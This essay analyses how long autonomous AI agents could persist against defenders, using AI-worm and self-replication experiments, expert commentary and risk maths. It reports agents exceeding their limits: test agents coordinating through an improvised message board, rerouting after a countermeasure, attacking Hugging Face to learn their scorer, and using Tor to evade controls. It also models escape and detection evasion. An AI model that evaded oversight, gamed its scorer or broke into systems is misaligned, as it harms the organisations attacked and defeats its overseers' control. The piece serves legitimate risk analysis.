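# Limits on the persistence of autonomous AI adversaries

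## Persistent adversaries, one-shot weapons and the severity tail

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without any action by a user. The Morris worm of November 1988, the first to cause widespread disruption, infected thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of those then connected to the internet. Most worms since then have also carried out instructions that people wrote before release, on any machine where those instructions work. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses each action after reading the result of the last. It is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools such as a command line. In 2026 researchers built worms that run on AI agents, and agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's servers. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across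 smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since warned of AI botnets (networks of hijacked devices under common control) that would resist attempts to remove them.

Security researchers disagree about how long an agent could keep operating against people's wishes. How much harm it would do is a separate question, because an agent could persist for a long time without being very destructive.

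### A scripted worm and an agent that revises its plan

In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread through a Windows flaw for which a patch had existed for months. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) points out that some worms carry several methods of attack, but their designers choose the whole set before release, so defenders have been able to stop the spread by patching a finite list of flaws. Such a worm is a fire-and-forget weapon, because its makers fix its behaviour at release and it does not respond to countermeasures. It may survive for years on machines that nobody updates, but once defenders find a countermeasure that works against it, that countermeasure keeps working.

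Guan and colleagues built a worm that could change its approach when an attack failed, and released it inside a sealed virtual network. It ran on an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For each machine, the agent proposed a plan, checked it against a record of what had already failed there, took one step, summarised the result and judged whether it was making progress. This let it make use of error messages. After several failures in a row, it tried a different hypothesis about the machine's weakness, and eventually moved to a different machine. Some of this flexibility came from the surrounding software, because the model tended to repeat failed approaches and the researchers had to write rules that forced it to drop them.

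In 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. But the researchers had planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine, and none of the machines ran any active defence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can adjust to its targets, but it doesn't show how one would adjust to defenders. Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, did involve people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI kept up potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations in those tests, and tried to trick some of them into adding malware to an open-source project.

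A persistent adversary, in the strict sense, is an autonomous agent that acts against its targets' interests for weeks or longer and adapts to what defenders do, which is why the difference between targets and defenders matters. The laboratory worm meets neither condition, because it ran for one week against a passive network. The definition does not require intent. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He may well be right, but such agents could still be persistent adversaries to whoever owns the servers.

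Until now, people have had to adapt malware to new targets. Mirai, a botnet of home routers and cameras, was behind a 2016 attack that cut many users off from Amazon, Twitter and other large sites. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of it, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but that each new chip design needed human work, at least to recompile the code. He expects AI to change who does that work and the economics of attack and defence, but not to produce new kinds of attack. He also did not find Anthropic's demonstration of the idea compelling. If Bailey is right, past botnets run by people are a fair guide to botnets run by AI agents, except that agents would adapt them faster and more cheaply.

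### Four things that go by the name of persistence

In computer security, persistence usually means that an intruder keeps access to one machine after a restart or a password change. The owner can fix this by cleaning or replacing that machine.

A running agent consists of a model executing somewhere and a memory of what it has done so far. It ends when it reaches the limit of its run or when someone stops the process, whether or not the foothold remains. OpenAI called the main model in its July 2026 incident a "highly-persistent internal model", and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) repeats the label. The label presumably describes a disposition to keep working at a task where other models would give up. However strong that disposition is, the model's agents still stop when their runs end.

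A population of copies can outlast all of its members, so it can persist without holding on to any particular machine. Guan and colleagues deliberately built their worm without features that make malware hard to remove, yet surviving copies could reinfect a machine after its owner had cleaned it. When one of the machines running the worm's model went down, others took over its work. Palisade Research, a group in the United States, had models break into computers with planted flaws, copy themselves and attack further machines from the copies. Euronews (2026) reported that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere. A defender has to remove nearly all of the copies before the rest can spread again, which is much harder than removing any one copy.

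Finally, one agent can hand a goal to another, even if neither has copied itself. The OpenAI incident is the best-documented case. In July 2026 the company was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on its own computers, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a software repository. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agent that founded the board passed a dossier of its work to its designated successor, a later agent with the same task, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Resetting an agent's working environment would roll back its memory but leave its messages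 on the board.

This shared effort also survived a countermeasure. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the same repository since training runs in May, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. OpenAI took the repository offline and rebuilt it in early July, and on 8 July agents began leaving messages by a different route. Many runs ended at the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. METR attributes the drop partly to those runs ending and partly to the attack having found little useful information about the scorer. The goal had passed easily between agents, but pursuing it seems to have required many agents running at once. This is uncertain, because OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after 13 July, a period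 that METR did not examine.

### Three kinds of agent and their off switches

Who can stop an agent depends largely on where its inference happens, inference being the running of a trained model to produce output.

An API-dependent agent does its reasoning on a model that a company hosts, which it reaches over the network with an account or key. The company can see what the account is doing and can close it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged unusual patterns of automated activity. Several outside experts doubted that the operation was as autonomous as the company suggested.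 Cutting off access stopped the model's share of the campaign, however large that share was, but the people behind it presumably kept whatever other tools they had.

A self-hosting agent runs its own copy of a model's weights on machines that it rents or has broken into, so no model provider can stop it by closing an account. Each machine's owner, and often a hosting company, can switch that machine off, but no one can switch off all of them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, slightly overstates this when he tells Gulf News that "there's no one to turn you off" once an agent runs on hardware outside its developer's control. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's research makes a similar distinction between replicators that carry their own weights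 and those that use stolen credentials to get inference from commercial providers.

This kind of independence makes an agent large. A security expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and the largest models run to hundreds of gigabytes. The model Guan and colleagues used was much smaller and fitted on a single data-centre graphics processor.

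A lab-internal agent runs on its developer's own computers, in training, testing or staff use, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. The developer can end the run or cut the network connection without asking anyone. In theory, this makes it the easiest kind of agent to shut down completely, but someone has to see a reason to do so. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's concession that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response".

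An agent can also move from one kind to another. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, he considered the first two to have already happened and the other two to be hypothetical but perhaps near. Full escape would presumably turn a lab-internal agent into a self-hosting one that the developer could no longer shut down.

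### Severity and its tail

The severity of an event, S, is the total harm it does, in dollars, lives or some other unit. Severity varies a great deal from event to event, and P(S > s), the chance that the harm exceeds some level s, describes this variation. The severity tail is the part of the distribution that covers the rare, largest events.

Two standard shapes show how much the tail can matter. Let m be the median severity, so that half of all events are worse than m. Under an exponential distribution,

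P(S > s) = 2^(−s/m),

and every further m of harm halves the chance. The tail is thin. Under a power law, for s of at least m,

P(S > s) = ½ × (s/m)^(−α),

and the chance falls by a constant factor each time the harm *multiplies* by ten. The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail.

| Harm relative to the median | Exponential | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 1 |
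|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| More than 100 times | about 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| More than 1,000 times | about 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Under the exponential distribution, events more than ten times the median contribute less than 1% of the average harm, so a planner could more or less ignore them. Under a power law with exponent 1, events between 100 and 1,000 times the median contribute as much to the average as those between 10 and 100 times, because they are ten times larger and ten times rarer. Each further tenfold band contributes the same amount, until harm reaches some physical or economic limit. A tail is fat when probability falls so slowly with severity that a few extreme events can dominate expected harm.

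Damage from past cyberattacks does not look exponential. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI says that NotPetya, a 2017 worm that was possibly the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost $10 billion, while other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. If, purely for illustration, the median among those very large attacks is $300 million, NotPetya cost about 33 times the median. The chance of an attack at least that large would be about 1 in 10 billion under an exponential distribution, compared with about 1 in 70 under a power law with exponent 1 and 1 in 2,200 with exponent 2. One outlier cannot settle the exponent, and these damage estimates are rough. Halstead himself thinks that even $10 billion is not a world-changing sum.

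NotPetya was also a fire-and-forget weapon. It did enormous damage even though it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, which Microsoft had patched months earlier. An attack can therefore be that destructive without being able to adapt.

### Hazard rate and growth rate

The hazard rate, one of two quantities that describe a persistent adversary's activity, is the chance per unit of time that an adversary still operating is stopped. At a constant hazard rate of 10% a week, half of adversaries would be stopped within about seven weeks, and roughly one in 240 would last a year. The rate could rise as defenders learn what to look for, or fall if the adversaries that are easiest to catch are stopped first.

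The growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time in the harm an adversary has done or can do. An agent that does $1 million of damage every week for a year does $52 million in total. If its weekly damage grows by 10% each week, the year's total is about $1.4 billion. Growth can be zero, or negative if targets close their gaps faster than the agent finds new ones. Under simple assumptions, the ratio of the hazard rate to the growth rate determines the tail exponent.

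Whether the ability to persist makes the largest disasters more likely or only makes small ones last longer depends largely on whether an adversary can have a low hazard rate and a high growth rate at the same time. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers think an AI worm has to trade stealth against speed of replication, because sending a model of several gigabytes to each new device produces traffic that defenders can notice. If replicating faster makes detection much more likely, the agents that survive longest will mostly be small and slow, and persistence will add long, minor incidents. If it makes detection only slightly more likely, or if the effect weakens as capable models shrink, some of the surviving agents will also have grown, and persistence could make the largest disasters more likely.

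## The case that persistence makes the worst outcomes worse

People who worry about persistent adversaries think an agent could be both hard to stop and able to grow. In their argument, the agent escapes its operator's control, acquires computing power and copies itself. It learns from failed attempts, outlasts the response, and uses the extra time to become more capable and do more harm. The argument depends most on this last step, because an agent that managed all the others could still end up as a long-lived nuisance, like the botnets that send spam for years.

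This idea predates the agents it now describes. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a set of abilities that includes making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to obtain more computing power. The paper warned that if a system can spread large numbers of copies outside human control, the risks become much harder to bound. Because this claim is about the worst outcomes, it could be true even if most escaped agents did very little.

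*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR's 2024 work, treats replication as different in kind from other dangerous capabilities because it lets AI systems operate beyond human oversight, while the others make existing risks larger. The paper concludes that monitoring a model provider's traffic or shutting down servers would then be ineffective. This conclusion is too strong, because each server's owner could still switch off the copy running there.

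### Getting free and making copies

The first premise is easier to meet than it seems, because an agent doesn't have to escape by itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* left escape out of its threshold so that the threshold would still be useful if someone leaked or stole a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights themselves, so no leak or theft is needed.

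An operator can also lose control of an agent they released on purpose. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen et al., Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, March 2026) describes three ways this could happen. The agent's behaviour may depart from what its operator intended, an adversary may tamper with its instructions or memory, or several agents may interact in ways nobody planned.

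Researchers have so far demonstrated the next two steps, acquiring computing power and copying, only on simplified or undefended networks. If an agent did manage them in the real world, even a very effective response could leave some copies running. Suppose a coordinated response has a 99% chance of removing each of 1,000 copies, independently of the others. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance of removing all 1,000 would be 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. If the ten survivors then doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks.

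Much of this argument assumes that defenders must stop each copy independently. Copies of one model share weights and often the surrounding software, so a weakness that defenders find in one is probably present in all. WannaCry, for example, contained a kill switch that let an outsider disable it. If defenders have a one-in-five chance of finding a weakness that lets them stop every copy, their chance of eliminating the population is at least one in five, whether it has ten copies or a million.

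Copying also spreads skill. A criminal group that loses its best hacker has to find or train another, which may take years. A new copy of a model has all the original's skill as soon as it starts running, and a file of notes can pass on what the original learned about its targets, as a dossier did in the OpenAI incident. Ee and colleagues think that one deployment of agents could do the work of hundreds or thousands of human operators at once. Even fairly unsophisticated attacks could do significant harm if a large population of copies carried them out. Computing power limits how many copies can work at once, because each needs its own inference.

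*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes an evolutionary argument that copies which are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will outcompete the rest. But selection requires differences that copies pass on, and copies of a single set of weights start out identical. The differences would have to come from their notes, their surrounding software or further training. Selection also favours the copies that survive best, which aren't necessarily the most harmful. If the quietest copies last longest, the population may end up being mostly agents whose activity nobody thinks is worth investigating.

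Whether an agent outlasts the response to it depends partly on when the responders stop looking. Ee and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional American intelligence project in 2029. During a test, a prototype agent escapes through a flaw in the software meant to contain it. Staff spend weeks removing it, then gradually return to other work once new detections stop. Months later, researchers in several countries report an unfamiliar group attacking cloud providers, and the analysts recognise its methods. Real responders would face the same difficulty, because detections can stop when every copy is gone or when the remaining copies are quiet.

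### Deterrence and software

Besides cleaning infected machines, governments deter attackers through arrests, sanctions and the threat of retaliation. States also seldom do as much damage as they could. Ee and colleagues give the example of the US National Security Agency, which has not tried to crash China's economy although it might have ways of doing serious harm. States hold back because they fear retaliation and because causing maximum damage rarely serves their long-term aims.

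Threats of punishment or retaliation seem unlikely to restrain a self-hosting agent that no longer has an operator. Nobody can imprison it or bomb its territory, and losing one copy does little harm to the population if others can carry on with the same goal. This probably matters most for the largest attacks, which deterrence now does most to prevent. Someone who shut down a national power grid would certainly attract the attention of intelligence services, which may never take an interest in a thief who steals card numbers. If software does not respond to such threats, it would lack one of the restraints that have kept the worst cyberattacks rare.

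Deterrence would still work on people, including an operator considering releasing such an agent and a company that might rent machines to it. Strong defences would also help, since an agent that plans ahead would presumably avoid targets where it expected to fail.

Ee and colleagues suggest that an agent that pursued resources at any cost, without patience or strategy, might eventually fail for that reason, but could cause massive collateral damage first. They would worry more about an agent that patiently pursued a destructive goal left over from a military task. They roughly compare such an agent to the Islamic State, and ask what a similar entity with the hacking skills of an elite intelligence unit could do in two years.

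### When such agents might arrive

Ee and colleagues define a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that can run a complex campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. On the scale they use, from the research organisation RAND, this means matching about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Attackers at this level carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which operates a major American fuel pipeline.

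Ee and colleagues name five core tactics for such an agent: establishing and maintaining infrastructure, coordinating its instances, acquiring computing power and money, evading detection and shutdown, and adapting and improving its capabilities. These largely match the premises of the argument for concern. A human operator can take over some of them, for instance by restoring the agent after a shutdown. An agent on its own must carry out all five, so the one it does worst may determine how long it lasts.

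The estimated dates come from extrapolating the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human professional would need. The target was a working month, about 192 hours, at a 50% success rate. METR had found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could complete software tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes at that success rate, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. The target is 4.9 doublings from there, which gives late 2028. For hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a length of 1 hour and 20 minutes, probably measured in mid-2025, with a doubling time of about eight months. That leaves 7.2 doublings, which gives the second quarter of 2030.

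The 2028–2030 range is only a rough estimate and could be wrong in either direction. If an agent needs to handle six months of work, the range moves to between 2030 and early 2032. The length of task GPT-5.2 can handle also falls to 55 minutes at an 80% success rate, which matters because some steps of an intrusion allow only one attempt. But attackers can often repeat a failed step with little effort, so a model that usually fails may still be good enough.

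The assumption of a steady pace already looks doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If each doubling took, for illustration, four months instead of seven, the calculation for software tasks would reach its target in the summer of 2027.

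Even so, Ee and colleagues think that loss of control is unlikely with the first such agents. A rogue agent would have to keep itself supplied with computing power and stick to its own objectives while its developer and others tried to reprogram it or shut it down. Early agents might run out of resources before they did much damage. Their objectives could also drift, because these are not rigidly coded, and this could make an agent more or less dangerous. Ee and colleagues still recommend preparing, partly because there may be little time between the first agent that can support itself and the first that is difficult to shut down.

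### Amodei's botnet warning

Amodei's own forecast has a much shorter timeline. He worries that a swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months using a "persistent botnet". He published the essay on 12 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so his window runs from March to September 2027. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep increasing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Even $200 billion would be 20 times the cost of NotPetya, but Amodei gives the damage figure in passing, without a calculation.

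Amodei's warning starts from the OpenAI incident of July 2026. He accepts that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend) could have caused a catastrophe, and that capabilities are rising fast.

That is a reasonable argument about how much damage a swarm could do, but a weaker one about how long a swarm could last. The July agents were internal to the lab and depended on OpenAI's own computers. To maintain a botnet against its developer's wishes, a swarm would also need computing power that the developer could not switch off. Amodei's forecast also covers only what a swarm could be capable of, not whether one will do it.

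He does not appear to have revised the forecast since. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarised the September essay as a three-step plan for building AI more carefully, without mentioning the botnet, and then proposed legislation.

Anthropic had meanwhile given the idea more technical detail. In a post of 12 October, it projected that smaller models could become capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, The Korea Times reported. According to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, the company also predicted "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, but said this went beyond its experiments. Anthropic also suggested that slow replicators would be an early sign of faster and more aggressive ones.

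This supports a narrower claim than Amodei's. A small model that spends days on parts of the replication process is far from able to control the internet. The experts cited in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubt that Amodei's scenario is feasible. Others take the risk seriously but do not quantify it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* that the likelihood of models proliferating autonomously is still unknown but "not zero".

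### Turning time into harm

Even if an agent escapes, copies itself and survives the response, the outcome could still be fairly mild. Ee and colleagues describe a scenario in which constant pressure from the authorities keeps the population of rogue agents stable, much as law enforcement now does with cybercriminals. They call such agents the "roaches of the internet", which would overrun unprotected computers but not expand much further. Since agents in this scenario persist indefinitely with almost no growth, the case for worry needs a reason to think that more time would lead to much greater harm.

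One reason is that a persistent agent has time for longer plans. An agent inside an AI company is closely monitored, so to cause a catastrophe it would need to find a short sequence of extremely damaging actions, which would take extraordinary ability. An agent in the wild is monitored far less and could work through longer sequences, so presumably a less capable agent could achieve a similar result. Human attackers already use time this way. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which ran for roughly 9 to 15 months, intruders tampered with a widely used software product to reach its customers.

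More time also makes it more likely that an agent will do something harmful at a bad moment. If a rogue agent disrupted systems connected to nuclear command during a crisis, a government might blame a rival state and have only minutes to find out whether it was right. This could happen even if the agent were not growing and did not intend it. If the chance of this were 1% a year, it would be almost 10% over ten years, so the risk of an extreme disaster would rise roughly in proportion to the time the agent survived.

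Growing capability could make the effect much larger, but it is also the least certain part of the argument. An agent might improve its surrounding software or run more copies of itself, but training a new model from scratch takes resources on the scale of a leading AI company. It could perhaps switch to a stronger open-weight model when someone released one. But the new model might not pursue the old one's goals, so switching could end the project the agent was trying to advance.

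Ee and colleagues identify two developments that could upset the stable balance. The first is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after training. An agent could use what it learned to acquire more resources, then use those resources to learn more. Defenders might keep up because AI companies have more resources and don't need to hide, but concern for safety and reliability could slow the companies down.

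The second is protection by a weak government or corrupt officials, who could shelter an agent's machines for money, as militias in Myanmar shelter online scam centres. To arrange this, an agent would need much more negotiating skill than hacking requires, and it might have to pose as a human criminal group. The authors think runaway improvement and agents with state-like power are both unlikely but worth preparing for.

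This chain can look improbable because all six links have to hold. If each had an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain would be 1 in 64. People who worry about this outcome reply that there will be a great many agents and only one has to succeed. With 100 independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success is about 79%.

This reply works fairly well for the earlier links, where luck and carelessness vary from case to case. For example, one laboratory may contain its agents badly, or one set of machines may go unpatched. It works much less well for the last link, because whether an agent can turn survival into greater capability depends mostly on the state of the technology, which is much the same for every agent at a given time. If models cannot yet do this, even a hundred escapes would produce only minor adversaries, but once they can,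 a single escape may be enough to produce a major one.

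## The sceptical case: exposure, dependence and traceability

Most sceptics dispute an earlier step in the argument, that the agent can survive. An agent that operates against people's wishes has to keep its model running, hold on to the machines it uses, find money or steal computing power, and avoid notice. It has to do all of this every day, while defenders can fail for months and then stop it with a single discovery. An intruder has the advantage during a break-in, because it needs only one unpatched machine and defenders must protect every machine, but sceptics think the advantage passes to the defenders once the intruder has to stay.

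Some sceptics think an autonomous AI adversary wouldn't last. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that a model which keeps reappearing elsewhere as people shut it down is "completely unrealistic", given the data centres that today's best models need. Others accept that an agent might last, but expect it to be small, slow and mostly harmless. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that self-replicating models are real and on their way, but would struggle against well-secured devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, seems to hold a similar view. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he sees "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October post and says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis.

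A worm that survived for years on forgotten television boxes but did little would refute the strong version of the sceptical case and support the weak one. Evidence that agents can survive therefore counts against only some sceptics' views.

### What a small daily risk adds up to

Suppose the hazard rate is constant, at p per day. The chance that an agent lasts n days is then (1 − p)^n.

| Daily chance that defenders stop the agent | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 90 days | Lasts a year |
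|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 64% | 16% |
| 1% | 74% | 40% | 3% |
| 2% | 55% | 16% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% | 21% | 1% | 1 in 135 million |

An agent that has to solve several problems at once will find it hard to keep its daily risk low. If each of the five core tactics that Ee and colleagues list has a 1% chance per day of failing in a way that ends the agent, the combined risk is about 4.9% a day, and the agent has roughly a 1% chance of lasting 90 days. Perfecting one of the five would raise that chance only to 2.7%. To have even odds of lasting 90 days, the agent would have to fail at each tactic no more than about once in 650 days.

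In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate steps of replication. The best did consistently well at obtaining computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Models have since improved a great deal at copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts to break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. A persistent agent would also have to keep that copy running after someone started looking for it.

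Nobody knows what p is for a self-hosting agent in the real world, and the known incidents give conflicting evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent trying to plant malicious code in an open-source project used Tor, an anonymity network, to get round some restrictions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that the use of Tor was what first set off the institute's security alert, so the agent exposed itself by trying to avoid a control.

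Other agents have gone unnoticed for much longer. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Claude broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's security tests as early as April 2026. Anthropic found out only when it audited those tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity either, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

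A single intrusion gives its victim less to notice than an agent that stays for months, so these cases don't show that p would be low for a persistent adversary. They do suggest that the known cases are a biased sample. If only the clumsiest agents are detected, detection will look easier than it is. Gregory Allen, a former director at the US Defense Department's artificial intelligence centre, tells Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking is.

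### Dependence on computing power

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tells Sabin that an AI swarm's need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet costs its owner little once the devices are hijacked. A swarm can escape a model provider's control by switching to an open-weight model, but then it has to find hardware to run the model on.

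In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Thickstun says that agents would need human help to greatly increase their computing power, since advanced chips are scarce and subject to export restrictions. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, likewise expects the danger from criminals to arise only once they have enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

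The July incident fits this account because the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gulf News that an agent might get away from its developer by running on a cloud company's machines, either paying for the service itself or using someone's account without their knowledge. The agent would then depend on the cloud company, which would have an account to bill and could end the service. To pay the bill, the agent would have to deal with customers, employers or victims, who often keep records too. An investigator might need only one of these records to begin tracing it.

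A human partner could take over much of this work. Outside experts told Live Science that they worry less about AI running wild than about cybercriminals using agents to automate known techniques. A criminal can supply money and accounts, so the argument that an agent must solve many problems at once is strongest when the agent works entirely alone.

Thickstun also told Gulf News that the fear would be more realistic to him if there were theoretical evidence that one of these models could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had published practical evidence four months earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, a model that runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, copied itself in 33% of attempts. But when Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made copies, they copied Qwen's weights, not their own. Thickstun's point about size still holds for the most capable models, some of which may have more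 than 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

Zhou and Freeman (2026) try to answer this objection in Anthropic's October post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They argue that a small model spread across cheap household devices could do without large computers. To test whether a model could manage the copying, they set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model running on all eight in four of five trials.

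The experiment showed less than the post's title suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each machine. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The machines also had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success for this reason, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even so failed to demonstrate its headline.

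Kurtzer is right about what the experiment showed, but his point is a weaker objection to Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026, which depends on small models catching up with GLM-5.2 by then. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have said the summer of 2027. The models that can currently manage the whole process are too large for cheap devices. Sceptics can rely on that limit today, but if either forecast is right, they will need a different argument by the second half of 2027.

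Bailey tells Engadget that a real AI botnet might put only a small coordination tool on each device, which would take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. Because this avoids sending a whole model to every victim, it would probably be harder to notice than the design that Zhou and Freeman describe. But most of the devices would then depend on whichever machines ran the model, so defenders would again have something central to remove.

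### Diversity and negligence

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, has a different reason for doubting that agents could seize the internet. He tells CBS News that billions of devices connect through routers from many manufacturers, running different operating systems, so an attacker has no central point of control. "That diversity is a defense," he says. This is a good objection to Amodei's forecast about the entire internet, but it matters less for persistence, because an agent could survive for years in one small part of the network.

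Diversity among machines also doesn't rule out great harm. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, tells CBS News that an attack larger than July's could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet. Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, whatever routers they use. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Diversity may also become a weaker defence if agents get better at handling unfamiliar machines. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model ran a model on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

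In Global News, Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver raises the concern that there may be no single place to shut down a worm that runs across many devices. Li and Misra can both be right, because a network with no centre is hard both to capture and to clean.

Several critics blame the developers for what has happened so far. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, tells Gulf News that the Hugging Face hack was negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that it suits OpenAI to present its models as unstoppable. Sabin adds that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety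 classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, during the test.

If the negligence argument is right, the July incident is poor evidence about how an agent would fare against competent defenders. The argument gives good reason to think that people could stop such agents, but much less reason to think that they will, because an agent needs only some careless owners to find somewhere to survive. Martin, who was unimpressed by the television boxes, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in cybersecurity would see Anthropic's own testing safeguards as "sloppy". Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software, and they seem unlikely to do better than the companies that build the models.

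### Stealth against growth

Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between stealth and speed of replication. The same trade-off applies when an agent breaks into machines, earns or steals money and runs its model, because it has to do all of these to grow and somebody could notice any of them.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, described one form of the trade-off in May 2026, months before Amodei's warning. Responding to Palisade's study, he asked people to imagine the "noise" of sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every successful hack, Futurism reports. He also compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening with even a medium level of monitoring.

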